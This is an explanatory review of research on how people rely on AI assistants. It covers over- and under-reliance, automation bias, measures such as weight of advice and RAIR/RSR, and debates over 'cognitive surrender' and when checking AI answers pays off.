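# How reliance on AI assistants changes human reasoning and decisions, especially under stress

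## What relying on an AI assistant means and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a system that gives a person advice, answers or finished work, such as a hospital's diagnostic aid or a general chatbot. People who consult one often decide differently from people who think alone. Their decisions are usually better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong. Researchers have studied this since the early 1990s, first with automated machinery and cockpit instruments, then (mostly from about 2020) with AI that sorts cases into categories, and recently with chatbots.

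Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI program estimates 40%, and the pathologist looks again and settles on 30%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment built on this routine task. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least about 25% tumour cells, because with fewer it can miss a mutation. Moving from 20% to 30% crosses that threshold, so a small revision reverses a yes-or-no decision that matters for treatment, and the three numbers alone don't show whether the reversal was a good one.

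### Reliance and trust

Reliance on an AI assistant means acting on its output, a behaviour that an observer can record. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from older work on automation and illustrates it with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best available option. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but think a particular tip is wrong. People also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time.

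In experiments, too, people can report similar trust in an AI but rely on it differently. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. Half the participants also saw which words had driven the classifier's verdict. Both groups reported almost the same trust in the AI (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale). Yet after a wrong first answer, the group that saw the highlighted words took up correct advice in 39% of cases, compared with 30% in the other group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Participants who trusted the AI more did follow it somewhat more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but a trust questionnaire is still a poor substitute for observing what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) draw the same conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a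 review of 22 experiments.

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts a chatbot's code with a security hole they knew enough to spot. It also counts handing over a decision that the person should have kept as over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. Older writing on automation calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse."

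Under-reliance gets less attention, but it is not rare. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to create an error as to fix one. Some of that gap is expected, because people get more chances to reject good advice than bad when an AI is usually right. The experiment also compared four groups, each shown the advice in a different way. More important for defining reliance, the groups differed in how often they followed the AI but hardly at all in how well they told its good advice from its bad.

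Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when the AI is wrong, which requires telling the two cases apart. Nobody does this perfectly, and sometimes it is impossible. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish errors that follow a pattern from random ones. If an AI miscounts cells whenever the stain is too dark, a pathologist can learn to discount its counts on dark slides. If its errors have no visible pattern, the pathologist has no basis for judging which individual results to trust, and the most accurate policy is to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often.

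### Automation bias, anchoring and two kinds of thinking

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. It would explain repeated cases of over-reliance, a term that describes single events. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in aviation research as flight computers took over more of the work in the cockpit. It covers both commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a display wrongly reports a fire. An omission error is overlooking something because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot misses a failing engine because the display gave no warning.

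Experiments on AI advice mostly count commission errors, because they present people with a piece of advice and record what they do with it. Omission errors are harder to observe. If a chatbot's answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction and the reader never thinks to look for one, the error can't be traced to any incorrect sentence in the answer.

Anchoring is the more general habit of giving too much weight to the first piece of information one meets, even when it is irrelevant, and adjusting too little away from it. An AI's suggestion can act as an anchor if it arrives early. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of dogs. An image-recognition system put a red flag on any finding it rated at 60% or more. Findings rated just below and just above that cutoff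 should look much alike on the X-ray. Radiologists who saw the AI's output together with the image marked 20% of the findings just below the cutoff as present, and 48% of those just above it. Those who wrote down their own answer before seeing any AI output marked 25% and 40%, a smaller gap, which shows that the flag influenced them too, but less than it influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start.

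Psychologists often describe such effects by contrasting intuitive thinking, which is fast and automatic, with deliberate thinking, which is slow and takes effort. Daniel Kahneman popularised the labels System 1 and System 2 for them. This contrast suggests that people over-rely when they accept an answer on a quick impression, but getting them to stop and think may not be enough to prevent it. *Thinking Twice* (2026), a study of decisions made with generative AI, draws on a model in which deliberate thinking can go two ways once a person notices that something does not fit. The person may set the first impression aside and consider alternatives, or may look for reasons to support what they already believed. A pathologist could therefore think hard about the AI's 40% and only become better at defending it.

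### Weight of advice

To measure how much advice changed someone's answer, a researcher has to know what that person would have answered without it. The usual method comes from earlier research on how people take advice from each other. Participants answer alone, then see the advice, then answer again. Researchers call this the judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), for example, participants followed these three steps for each of 24 hotel reviews.

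When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

For the pathologist this gives (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a value of 1 means they fully adopted the advice. The final estimate is a weighted average of the first estimate and the advice, here 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so researchers often interpret the value as the adviser's share of the final judgement.

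Rosbach and colleagues collect some values to compare with the pathologist's 0.5. People taking advice typically move about 30% of the way towards it. One experiment with algorithmic advice found about 45%, and one with general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI's help found about 54%. If the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate, moving about halfway is generally reasonable, presumably because that treats the two sources as equally good. By this standard, the pathologist's response was reasonable, and people typically give advice too little weight.

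The measure has several problems. If the pathologist's first estimate had also been 40%, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. Researchers usually drop such cases, although agreement with an AI may well affect people, for example by making them more confident. When the first estimate and the advice differ only slightly, small revisions can produce extreme weights. For example, someone who starts at 39%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 41% gets a weight of 2. Some people also move away from the advice, which makes the weight negative. Many researchers clip weights to the range from 0 to 1, which hides both patterns.

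Rosbach and colleagues use a variant that keeps values between 0 and 1 by dividing the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. For the pathologist, the result is again 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If the pathologist had reacted against the AI and gone down from 20% to 10%, the ordinary weight would be −0.5, which indicates rejection. The variant would give 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, the same score as for a person who went up to 25%.

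A weight of zero is ambiguous too. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the possibility that people make some use of advice even when their number does not change. A pathologist might check the slide again because of the AI's estimate of 40%, find nothing new and stay at 20%. The formula would count this as no influence.

The biggest gap in the weight of advice is that it does not depend on the correct answer. The pathologist's weight is 0.5 whether the true share of tumour cells is 38% or 18%. If it is 38%, the pathologist improved the estimate by moving and should have moved further. If it is 18%, moving made a nearly perfect estimate worse and took it across the sequencing threshold in the wrong direction.

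### RAIR and RSR

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take into account whether the answers are correct. They excluded cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because an observer can't tell whether that person relied on the AI or on themselves. Each measure scores one of the two remaining kinds of disagreement.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the proportion of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the proportion in which a person keeps a correct first answer, among those where the AI was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance.

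Take 100 yes-or-no cases, and assume that the person keeps the first answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | What the person does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | Keeps the answer | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 30 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

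RAIR is 30/40, or 0.75. RSR is 4/10, or 0.4. The person unaided gets 55 out of 100 right (45 + 10), the AI alone gets 85 (45 + 40), and the two together get 79 (45 + 30 + 4).

This person over-relies badly on the AI, because they gave up a correct answer in six of the ten cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The advice added those 6 errors but removed 30, so they got 24 more cases right than they would have alone. The RSR of 0.4, reported alone, would suggest that the AI is damaging this person's decisions, while the rise from 55 to 79 correct answers would hide the over-reliance.

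There is also the matter of the missing six points between 79 and 85. Schemmer and colleagues use a demanding standard for appropriate reliance, under which person and AI together must beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Beating the AI alone comes down to a simple inequality. The correct answers that the person rescues from bad advice must outnumber the correct answers that the person throws away by refusing good advice:

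$$\text{RSR} \times 10 > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times 40$$

The left side is 4 and the right side is 10, so the pair falls six short of the AI. Even a person who rejected the AI's bad advice in all ten cases would only match the AI, because refusing good advice in ten others would cancel the gain. When the AI is much better than the person, most of the potential loss comes from under-reliance, because there are many more chances to refuse good advice than to accept bad advice.

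There are other ways to score these decisions besides RAIR and RSR, and the choice makes a large difference. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overestimate their own competence, compares several measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, which is 86 out of 100 in the example. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, which is 36 out of 50, or 0.72. Both measures count the 30 switches to correct AI advice and the 6 switches to incorrect advice in the same way.

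Published rates of over-reliance are even harder to compare, because researchers divide by different things, and one person's answers to the same 100 cases can give a rate of 6%, 60% or 73%. RSR implies that the person over-relied in 60% of the cases where their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues also count right answers overturned by wrong advice, but divide by all assisted judgements, which gives 6%. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 experiments, ignores the first answer and counts every case in which the person's final answer matched the AI's wrong advice. That gives 11 of the 15 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 73%, including five in which the person would have been wrong anyway.

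None of these numbers shows how a person arrived at the answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that outcome-based measures cannot distinguish active, reasoned reliance from blind compliance. Somebody who checked the AI's argument and accepted it gets the same score as somebody who adopted the answer with minimal scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", a term used by *PAUSE* (2026), among others. The difference would show only on a later question where the AI is wrong in a way that checking would catch.

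### What asking for a first answer does to the result

Weight of advice, RAIR and RSR all require an answer from the person before they see the AI's advice, so 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for one at least some of the time. Committing to an answer may change how a person treats the advice that follows, because they have already done the work, they have a position to defend, and their own answer has become the anchor.

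In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Without the highlighted words, they switched to correct advice in only 30% of the cases where they had started out wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 72% of the cases where they had started out right. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that answering first partly explains the low rate of switching. If so, the 30% figure partly reflects the design of the experiment, not just how people respond to AI advice.

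The most direct evidence comes from Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, in which eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start and eight had to record a diagnosis first. The eight who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, which is about 5% of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed. When the AI flagged a finding, they marked it as present 65% of the time, against 71% for the radiologists who saw the flags at once. Answering first made people less likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. On the findings where the correct diagnosis was least in dispute, radiologists who answered first were a little more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and a little less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small and, with 19 participants, uncertain, but they are in the expected direction, and the participants were professionals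 doing a version of their own job.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in earlier research, in which asking people to decide first reduces their reliance on wrong recommendations, but experts who decide first also make less use of an AI that is more accurate than they are.

There is contrary evidence from studies of advice between humans, however. In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared people who formed their own judgement first with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it. They seem to have used the number as a starting point and then felt obliged to adjust it slightly up or down. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes one of the tasks, in which 1,232 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph.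 When the advice was absurd, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40, those who saw it first were pulled towards it. When the advice was sensible, they adjusted away from it and lost accuracy. People who guessed first did better in both situations, and getting advice in either order was better than getting none.

Experiments that ask people for a first answer before showing them advice might overstate, rather than understate, reliance on good numerical advice from a stranger. The age-guessing and radiology results both show that people who have not yet formed a view are easier to mislead with bad advice, which is the case that matters most for over-reliance.

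This makes the measurements hard to apply to chatbots, since people often open a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that the old measures fit conversational AI at all. Weight of advice and RAIR are based on one recommendation and one decision. In a conversation, the user asks, gets a long reply, keeps some of it, asks again and may end up with a different question. The chatbot may also have shaped which options the user thought of, and comparing the user's first and last answers would not show this. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) makes a similar point about everyday use, where people rework their queries and combine parts of several replies instead of accepting or overriding a single suggestion.

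To get around this, researchers can plant errors in an AI's replies and count how many remain in the user's work, track whether users click through to sources, or measure how much of the AI's text ends up in a finished document. They can also leave out the first answer and compare people who have the AI with people who do not. This design doesn't show when individuals change their minds, but it keeps the order of events closer to ordinary life.

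*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this pattern. Participants received six questions chosen to be hard for them and likely to make the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, invent an answer. They could consult the AI before entering their own response. The researchers counted how often people withheld judgement, either by leaving a blank or by admitting that they did not know. AI advice made people less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. RAIR and RSR cannot measure this effect because both require an initial answer, right or wrong, and some of these participants would have given none without the AI.

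## The view that AI assistants replace people's own reasoning

The oldest version of this view comes from industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens to plant operators when a computer takes over routine control of a process. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but they can only automate tasks they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, which is mostly watching the computer and stepping in when something goes wrong.

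Automation makes both of these jobs harder. Stepping in takes skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who only monitors the process for long enough may lose this skill. Operators also tend to have to step in when the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than normal operation does.

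People are also poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also ask operators to check the computer's work, even though they usually installed it because it does the job better than the operators.

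Bainbridge also considered computers that only give advice. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out what to do themselves, and they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". People now have a similar worry about chatbots.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have been supervising an automated system do worse when they have to take over than if they had been running it themselves all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

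When a computer controls a reactor's temperature well for weeks, the operator has little reason to keep watching, and their attention drifts. An operator running the reactor by hand would have built up a mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This takes time, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. The operator who only supervises the computer has no such picture. If a cooling valve starts to stick, the computer compensates, which keeps the temperature normal and hides the worsening fault until the computer can compensate no further. When the alarm sounds, the out-of-practice operator has to quickly work out what state the reactor is in, remember how it behaves and act.

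The operator loses track of the current situation within a shift, but loses skill over a much longer period. Someone using an AI assistant could lose track of the situation on a single question, even if their skills are intact.

### The argument about AI assistants

Applied to people who consult a chatbot, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People catch a wrong answer mainly by doing some work on the problem themselves.
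2. They start that work when something feels doubtful.
3. An AI assistant gives a finished answer in fluent, confident prose, so less feels doubtful.
4. People will therefore often adopt the answer without working on the problem, whether or not it is right.
5. The less they work on problems, the worse they become at it.

If all this holds, people's decisions are about as good as the assistant's, and people have trouble noticing when the assistant fails. Bainbridge's discussion of operators supports the claims about work and practice. The claims about doubt come mainly from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Wharton School researchers Shaw and Nave (2026).

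### Tri-System Theory

Shaw and Nave add a System 3 to the familiar pair of intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2). System 3 is reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI system that responds to its user. They call it a separate system because it can replace the other two as well as help them. It can give a person options to deliberate about, or prompt them to think by contradicting a hunch. It can also supply an answer before intuition does, or make deliberation seem unnecessary.

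A puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short questions with tempting wrong answers, illustrates the possible routes. Shaw and Nave adapted the test for their experiments. Its best-known question gives the total price of a bat and a ball as $1.10, with the bat $1.00 dearer than the ball, and asks for the ball's price. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

| Route | What the person does |
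|---|---|
| Intuition | Answers "10 cents" at once |
| Deliberation | Thinks of 10 cents, notices that the total would be $1.20, and works out 5 cents |
| Cognitive offloading | Sets up the equation, has the AI solve it, and checks the result against the question |
| Cognitive surrender | Reads the question, asks the AI, and gives its answer without checking |
| Autopilot | Pastes in the question unread and submits whatever comes back |
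| Mixed routes | Checks the AI's answer before adopting or rejecting it, or adopts it and finds reasons afterwards |

Offloading differs from surrender in who controls the reasoning. People who offload choose what to delegate and fit the result into their own thinking, while people who surrender adopt the AI's judgement as well as its output. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that they do so "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they regard as specific errors with automated tools, whereas surrender is a broader tendency to stop deliberating once the AI has answered.

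Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe "belief offloading", in which people hand over to an AI the work of forming and maintaining their beliefs. They class this as a kind of offloading, so on their account something like surrender is an extreme form of offloading rather than a separate category. This may better describe how people ordinarily use AI. Someone who signs a contract after asking a chatbot to summarise it has delegated a defined task and also most of the judgement about whether to sign.

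### Why doubt might not arise

On the two-system account, people deliberate mostly when they sense a conflict or feel unsure. Some people who think of 10 cents feel that it is slightly off, and check. Shaw and Nave argue that a fluent, confident answer weakens this feeling, because people treat the answer as authoritative and examine it less. Human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to weigh what they say. A chatbot, in Shaw's words to Wharton Executive Education, "carries few markers of doubt". *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) similarly proposes that the optimisation that makes chatbots useful may also give them features that get past the defences people evolved for evaluating what others tell them.

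In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people withheld judgement less often when they had AI advice. This is some evidence for this, but people who simply trusted the AI, or wanted to save effort, would have behaved the same way. Shaw and Nave found that participants were more confident in their answers when they had access to AI, but did not measure whether a feeling of doubt arose and then faded.

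The two-system account is also contested. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises the assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers, and the usual accounts of how people switch to deliberation. The philosopher Neil Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, cites evidence that for some people the correct answer to these puzzles is the intuitive one. Such a person could reject a chatbot's "10 cents" without deliberating, so resisting a wrong answer doesn't show that someone stopped to think. Shaw and Nave's explanation centres on the switch to deliberation, which is one of the less settled parts of the theory they build on.

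### Why a chatbot might differ from a calculator

People have long handed mental work to tools and still think, but Shaw and Nave argue that earlier tools took over only part of the work. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave says that people offload part of their cognition to a calculator or GPS, whereas AI can "replace thinking itself". In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a calculator doesn't help someone who has decided to subtract $1.00 from $1.10, because the mistake is in choosing that calculation. A chatbot takes the question as written, chooses the method, does the working and gives the answer.

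*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of problems given to mathematics students: word problems, which a student can copy whole into a chatbot and answer within seconds, and graph problems, which the student has to read and manipulate on the screen. Sorting problems by whether the whole question fits in a prompt makes sense mainly if chatbots can replace a student's reasoning, not just speed up the calculations.

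One advantage of a chatbot over a calculator is that it can show its working. Bainbridge thought operators could check a computer's decisions in detail only if they could follow its methods and keep up with its pace. A written explanation partly meets that condition. But Bainbridge also cited research that people remember material better when they have processed its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they did not have to think about it. People may likewise learn less from a polished explanation.

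### Why pressure should make matters worse

Holders of this view expect surrender to be more common when people are short of time, know little about the subject or face a complex task. In Shaw and Nave's account of doubt, the internal check that notices a conflict is less likely to trigger when people hurry, and accepting an answer already on the screen is the easiest option. Bainbridge argues that a person who must act at once can act only on minimal information. Together, these effects give a hurried person less chance of noticing an error and less information to act on if they do notice it.

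But pressure can instead make people take back control from a computer. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let the computer handle most assignments when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Perhaps they did not trust it with the hard cases. Shaw and Nave directly tested the effect of time pressure in their second experiment, which set a limit of 30 seconds per question.

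### Whether the theory needs a third system

Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, argue that cognitive surrender is what philosophers already call epistemic deference, which means accepting a claim on someone else's authority. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without understanding it adopts a judgement that somebody else produced, which is much how Shaw and Nave describe cognitive surrender. Ganapini and colleagues expect that if a confident human adviser gave the same wrong answers as the AI, people would also follow most of them and feel surer of themselves. They also find the theory's language inconsistent, because "System 3" implies that the AI is one of a person's own cognitive systems, while "surrender" implies that it is an outside source.

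The critics have a competing theory to promote. Chiriatti introduced "System 0", in which AI shapes what people see before they start thinking, for example by ranking their search results. But their objection holds without that theory. None of Shaw and Nave's three experiments included a human adviser, so none could show that people treat a chatbot's answer differently from a person's. Shaw and Nave also found that people's accuracy rose and fell with the AI's, especially among those who used it more, but the same would happen with any source that people often copied.

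In the Wharton Executive Education article, Shaw replies that a human expert covers one field and is not always available, while a chatbot will answer on any subject at any moment. This could make deference far more frequent, which would matter a great deal in practice, but Ganapini and colleagues would call it a difference of degree and no reason to add a system to the mind. Some of the best evidence against their view comes from experiments they cite themselves, in which Glickman and Sharot found that people's biases grew more when they interacted with a biased AI than when they interacted with other people. If that holds for reasoning problems too, ordinary deference would not fully explain how chatbots affect people's reasoning.

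Two of the theory's claims go beyond automation bias and ordinary advice-taking. One, as Nave told Knowledge at Wharton, is that the mere existence of System 3 changes how people use intuition and deliberation. On a strong reading, people should reason differently even on questions where they don't consult the AI. Shaw and Nave's data give this little support. In their second experiment, participants who opened the chatbot once or never were about as accurate as participants answering a question without it. But the first group chose how little to use the chatbot, and may have been unusually independent to begin with.

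The other claim is that people who surrender don't realise they have done so. If so, they differ from the patient, who knows that the diagnosis is the doctor's. Shaw and Nave did not test this claim, because their participants opened the chat window themselves and presumably knew where the answer came from. A study could test it by asking people a week later which answers they had worked out alone.

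### Telling surrender from reasonable deference

Shaw and Nave accept that following an AI can be the best policy when it is more accurate than the person, so surrender is "not inherently irrational". In their account, following an AI is surrender when the person doesn't scrutinize its answer, but they classify it by outcome. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and overriding it with a correct answer as offloading. Like other outcome-based measures, this one can't distinguish careful checking from blind acceptance. It also counts people as offloading if they ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the problem alone, although they handed over nothing.

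Shaw and Nave also counted some errors as surrender that the chatbot's bad advice did not cause. Its wrong answers were always the tempting ones, the equivalent of "10 cents", which many participants would have given anyway. The bad advice certainly caused some errors, though, because participants with a wrong chatbot did worse than people with no chatbot.

Levy's argument makes it even harder to treat such results as evidence of irrationality. Writing about the ordinary test, without any AI, Levy argues that the wording of the questions in effect recommends the tempting answer. People who accept the recommendation may be deferring to what looks like testimony, which is often sensible. Levy compares them to a detective who reasons well from misleading evidence and names the wrong culprit. Deference seems easier to justify when a chatbot states the answer outright and the person has usually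 found chatbots reliable. Some people also find these puzzles hard. In one experiment Levy cites, people chose from four options that did not include the tempting answer, and still picked a wrong one 27% of the time.

To separate surrender from deference, researchers would have to observe whether people doubted the AI's advice and checked it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that nearly all the studies it reviewed measure reliance, but often not scepticism or verification.

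Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people follow the AI because they believe it is usually right or because they have stopped evaluating its answers. They reasoned that people who believe it is usually right should rely on it less once they see it fail, while people who have stopped evaluating its answers should keep following it. After each question, they told participants in one group whether they had answered correctly, and paid them for correct answers. That group rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the control group, but still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave conclude that feedback and payment reduce surrender but don't eliminate it.

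The fact that participants kept following the chatbot is weak evidence for surrender. They saw only seven questions, which gave them little chance to learn how reliable it was, and some may have been unable to do better alone. Stronger evidence for the theory is that the group with feedback and payment also followed *correct* advice slightly more often than the control group. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas if they had only learned to distrust the chatbot, they would probably have followed its correct answers less. This suggests that they were examining the problems, and that some people in the control group could have done the same but didn't. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, the experiment can't show whether participants needed to learn that the chatbot made mistakes or only needed a reason to make the effort.

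## The view that relying on a good assistant is usually sensible

Someone who accepts an AI's answer without checking it may have stopped thinking, or may have judged that a check isn't worth the time. People routinely make that judgement about other sources. Few recalculate the interest on a bank statement or look up the studies behind a pharmacist's advice, and verifying everything would leave little time for anything else.

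On this view, most reliance on AI is sensible. Refusing advice also causes errors, and if an assistant is much more accurate than its user, refusing its advice may cause more errors than accepting it. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person lost ten right answers by refusing good advice and six by accepting bad advice.

### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe over-reliance as the result of a choice. People can do a task themselves, check the AI's answer, or rely on it without checking. They weigh, often unconsciously, the effort of doing or checking the work against what they stand to gain from it. For example, they rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss, because a mistake would matter.

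Vasconcelos and colleagues put this in words, but a simple version fits in one line. A check is worth making when

$$c < p \times d \times L$$

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches an error, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching it. A person who doesn't check loses *pL* on average. A person who checks pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the AI is wrong and the check misses it, which costs *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. The rule gives the point at which checking becomes cheaper.

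Suppose an employee asks a chatbot for a figure to put in a report. The chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 60% of its errors, and an uncaught error takes 60 minutes to fix later. It is then worth spending up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes on a check. If the chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 22 seconds, which is probably less than it takes to find the original source. But if an error would take 100 hours to fix, a check would be worth up to 36 minutes even at the 1% error rate.

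This version of the rule overstates the value of checking because it ignores the right answers that people wrongly reject. If the employee overturns 2% of the chatbot's right answers, and each of these mistakes also wastes an hour, the value of a check at the 5% error rate falls from 1.8 minutes to about 40 seconds. If the employee overturns more than roughly 3% of right answers, checking does more harm than good even if it takes no time. At the 1% error rate, that limit is about 0.6%, which a user who knows much less than the assistant could easily exceed.

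In five experiments with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people's reliance on an AI depends on how much work it takes to check its suggestions and how much they gain from being right. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone were about as accurate (83.5% in pilot tests), so neither the AI nor their own judgment was the obvious one to trust. When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they followed wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which took less work to check. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more.

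These results are hard to explain if people accept AI answers automatically. The effect of maze size is ambiguous, since some participants may have tried to check the bigger mazes and failed. But the effect of pay suggests that people were choosing how much effort to make, although someone who responds to effort and reward can still check far too little.

### What happens as assistants improve

As an assistant gets better, each check is worth less, so a user who follows the rule makes fewer checks and catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. The table applies the employee's numbers to 1,000 answers, assuming that a check takes one minute and that the employee follows the rule.

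| Chatbot's error rate | Value of a check | Does the employee check? | Wrong answers from the chatbot | Wrong answers left uncaught | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 minutes | Yes | 50 | 20 | 2,200 |
| 2.5% | 0.9 minutes | No | 25 | 25 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 0.36 minutes | No | 10 | 10 | 600 |

When the error rate halves from 5% to 2.5%, the number of wrong answers that get through rises from 20 to 25. The employee is still better off, because the time saved on checking outweighs the extra errors. But the employee's client is worse off, because the client gets the errors and none of the saved time. The rule works for everyone only if whoever decides whether to check also counts other people's losses.

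The chance of catching an error may fall too, because people, as Bainbridge pointed out, are poor at watching for rare events, and a very good assistant's errors may be harder to spot than a bad one's. If the employee's checks caught only 30% of errors at the 1% error rate, a check would be worth 11 seconds, and the employee would have even less reason to make it.

### Evidence that people use good advice too little

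Researchers have measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 directly measured over-reliance and eight directly measured under-reliance.

Older research found that people sometimes distrust algorithms and sometimes prefer them to human advisers. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, is often stronger among experts, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025). Seeing a mistake is a fair reason to trust an algorithm less, but people who then fall back on their own judgement ought to ask how often they are wrong themselves. In other settings, people show algorithm appreciation, a term from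 a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, which means they are more likely to follow the same advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

People also give advice too little weight in general. The average shift of about 30% towards advice that Rosbach and colleagues cite comes from a 2009 study, well before chatbots. Shifting this little does little harm when a human adviser is as accurate as the person, but more when an AI is much more accurate. Suppose the person and the adviser make independent errors of the same typical size. Moving halfway towards the advice cuts the person's typical error by 29%, and moving 30% of the way cuts it by 24%. If the adviser's typical error is instead half the person's, moving 30% of the way cuts the error by 28%, copying the advice outright cuts it by 50%, and moving 80% of the way, which is the best mixture, cuts it by 55%.

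There are fewer tests with chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians left much of its ability unused, though we can't tell from the scores whether they rejected good answers or never got the model to produce them.

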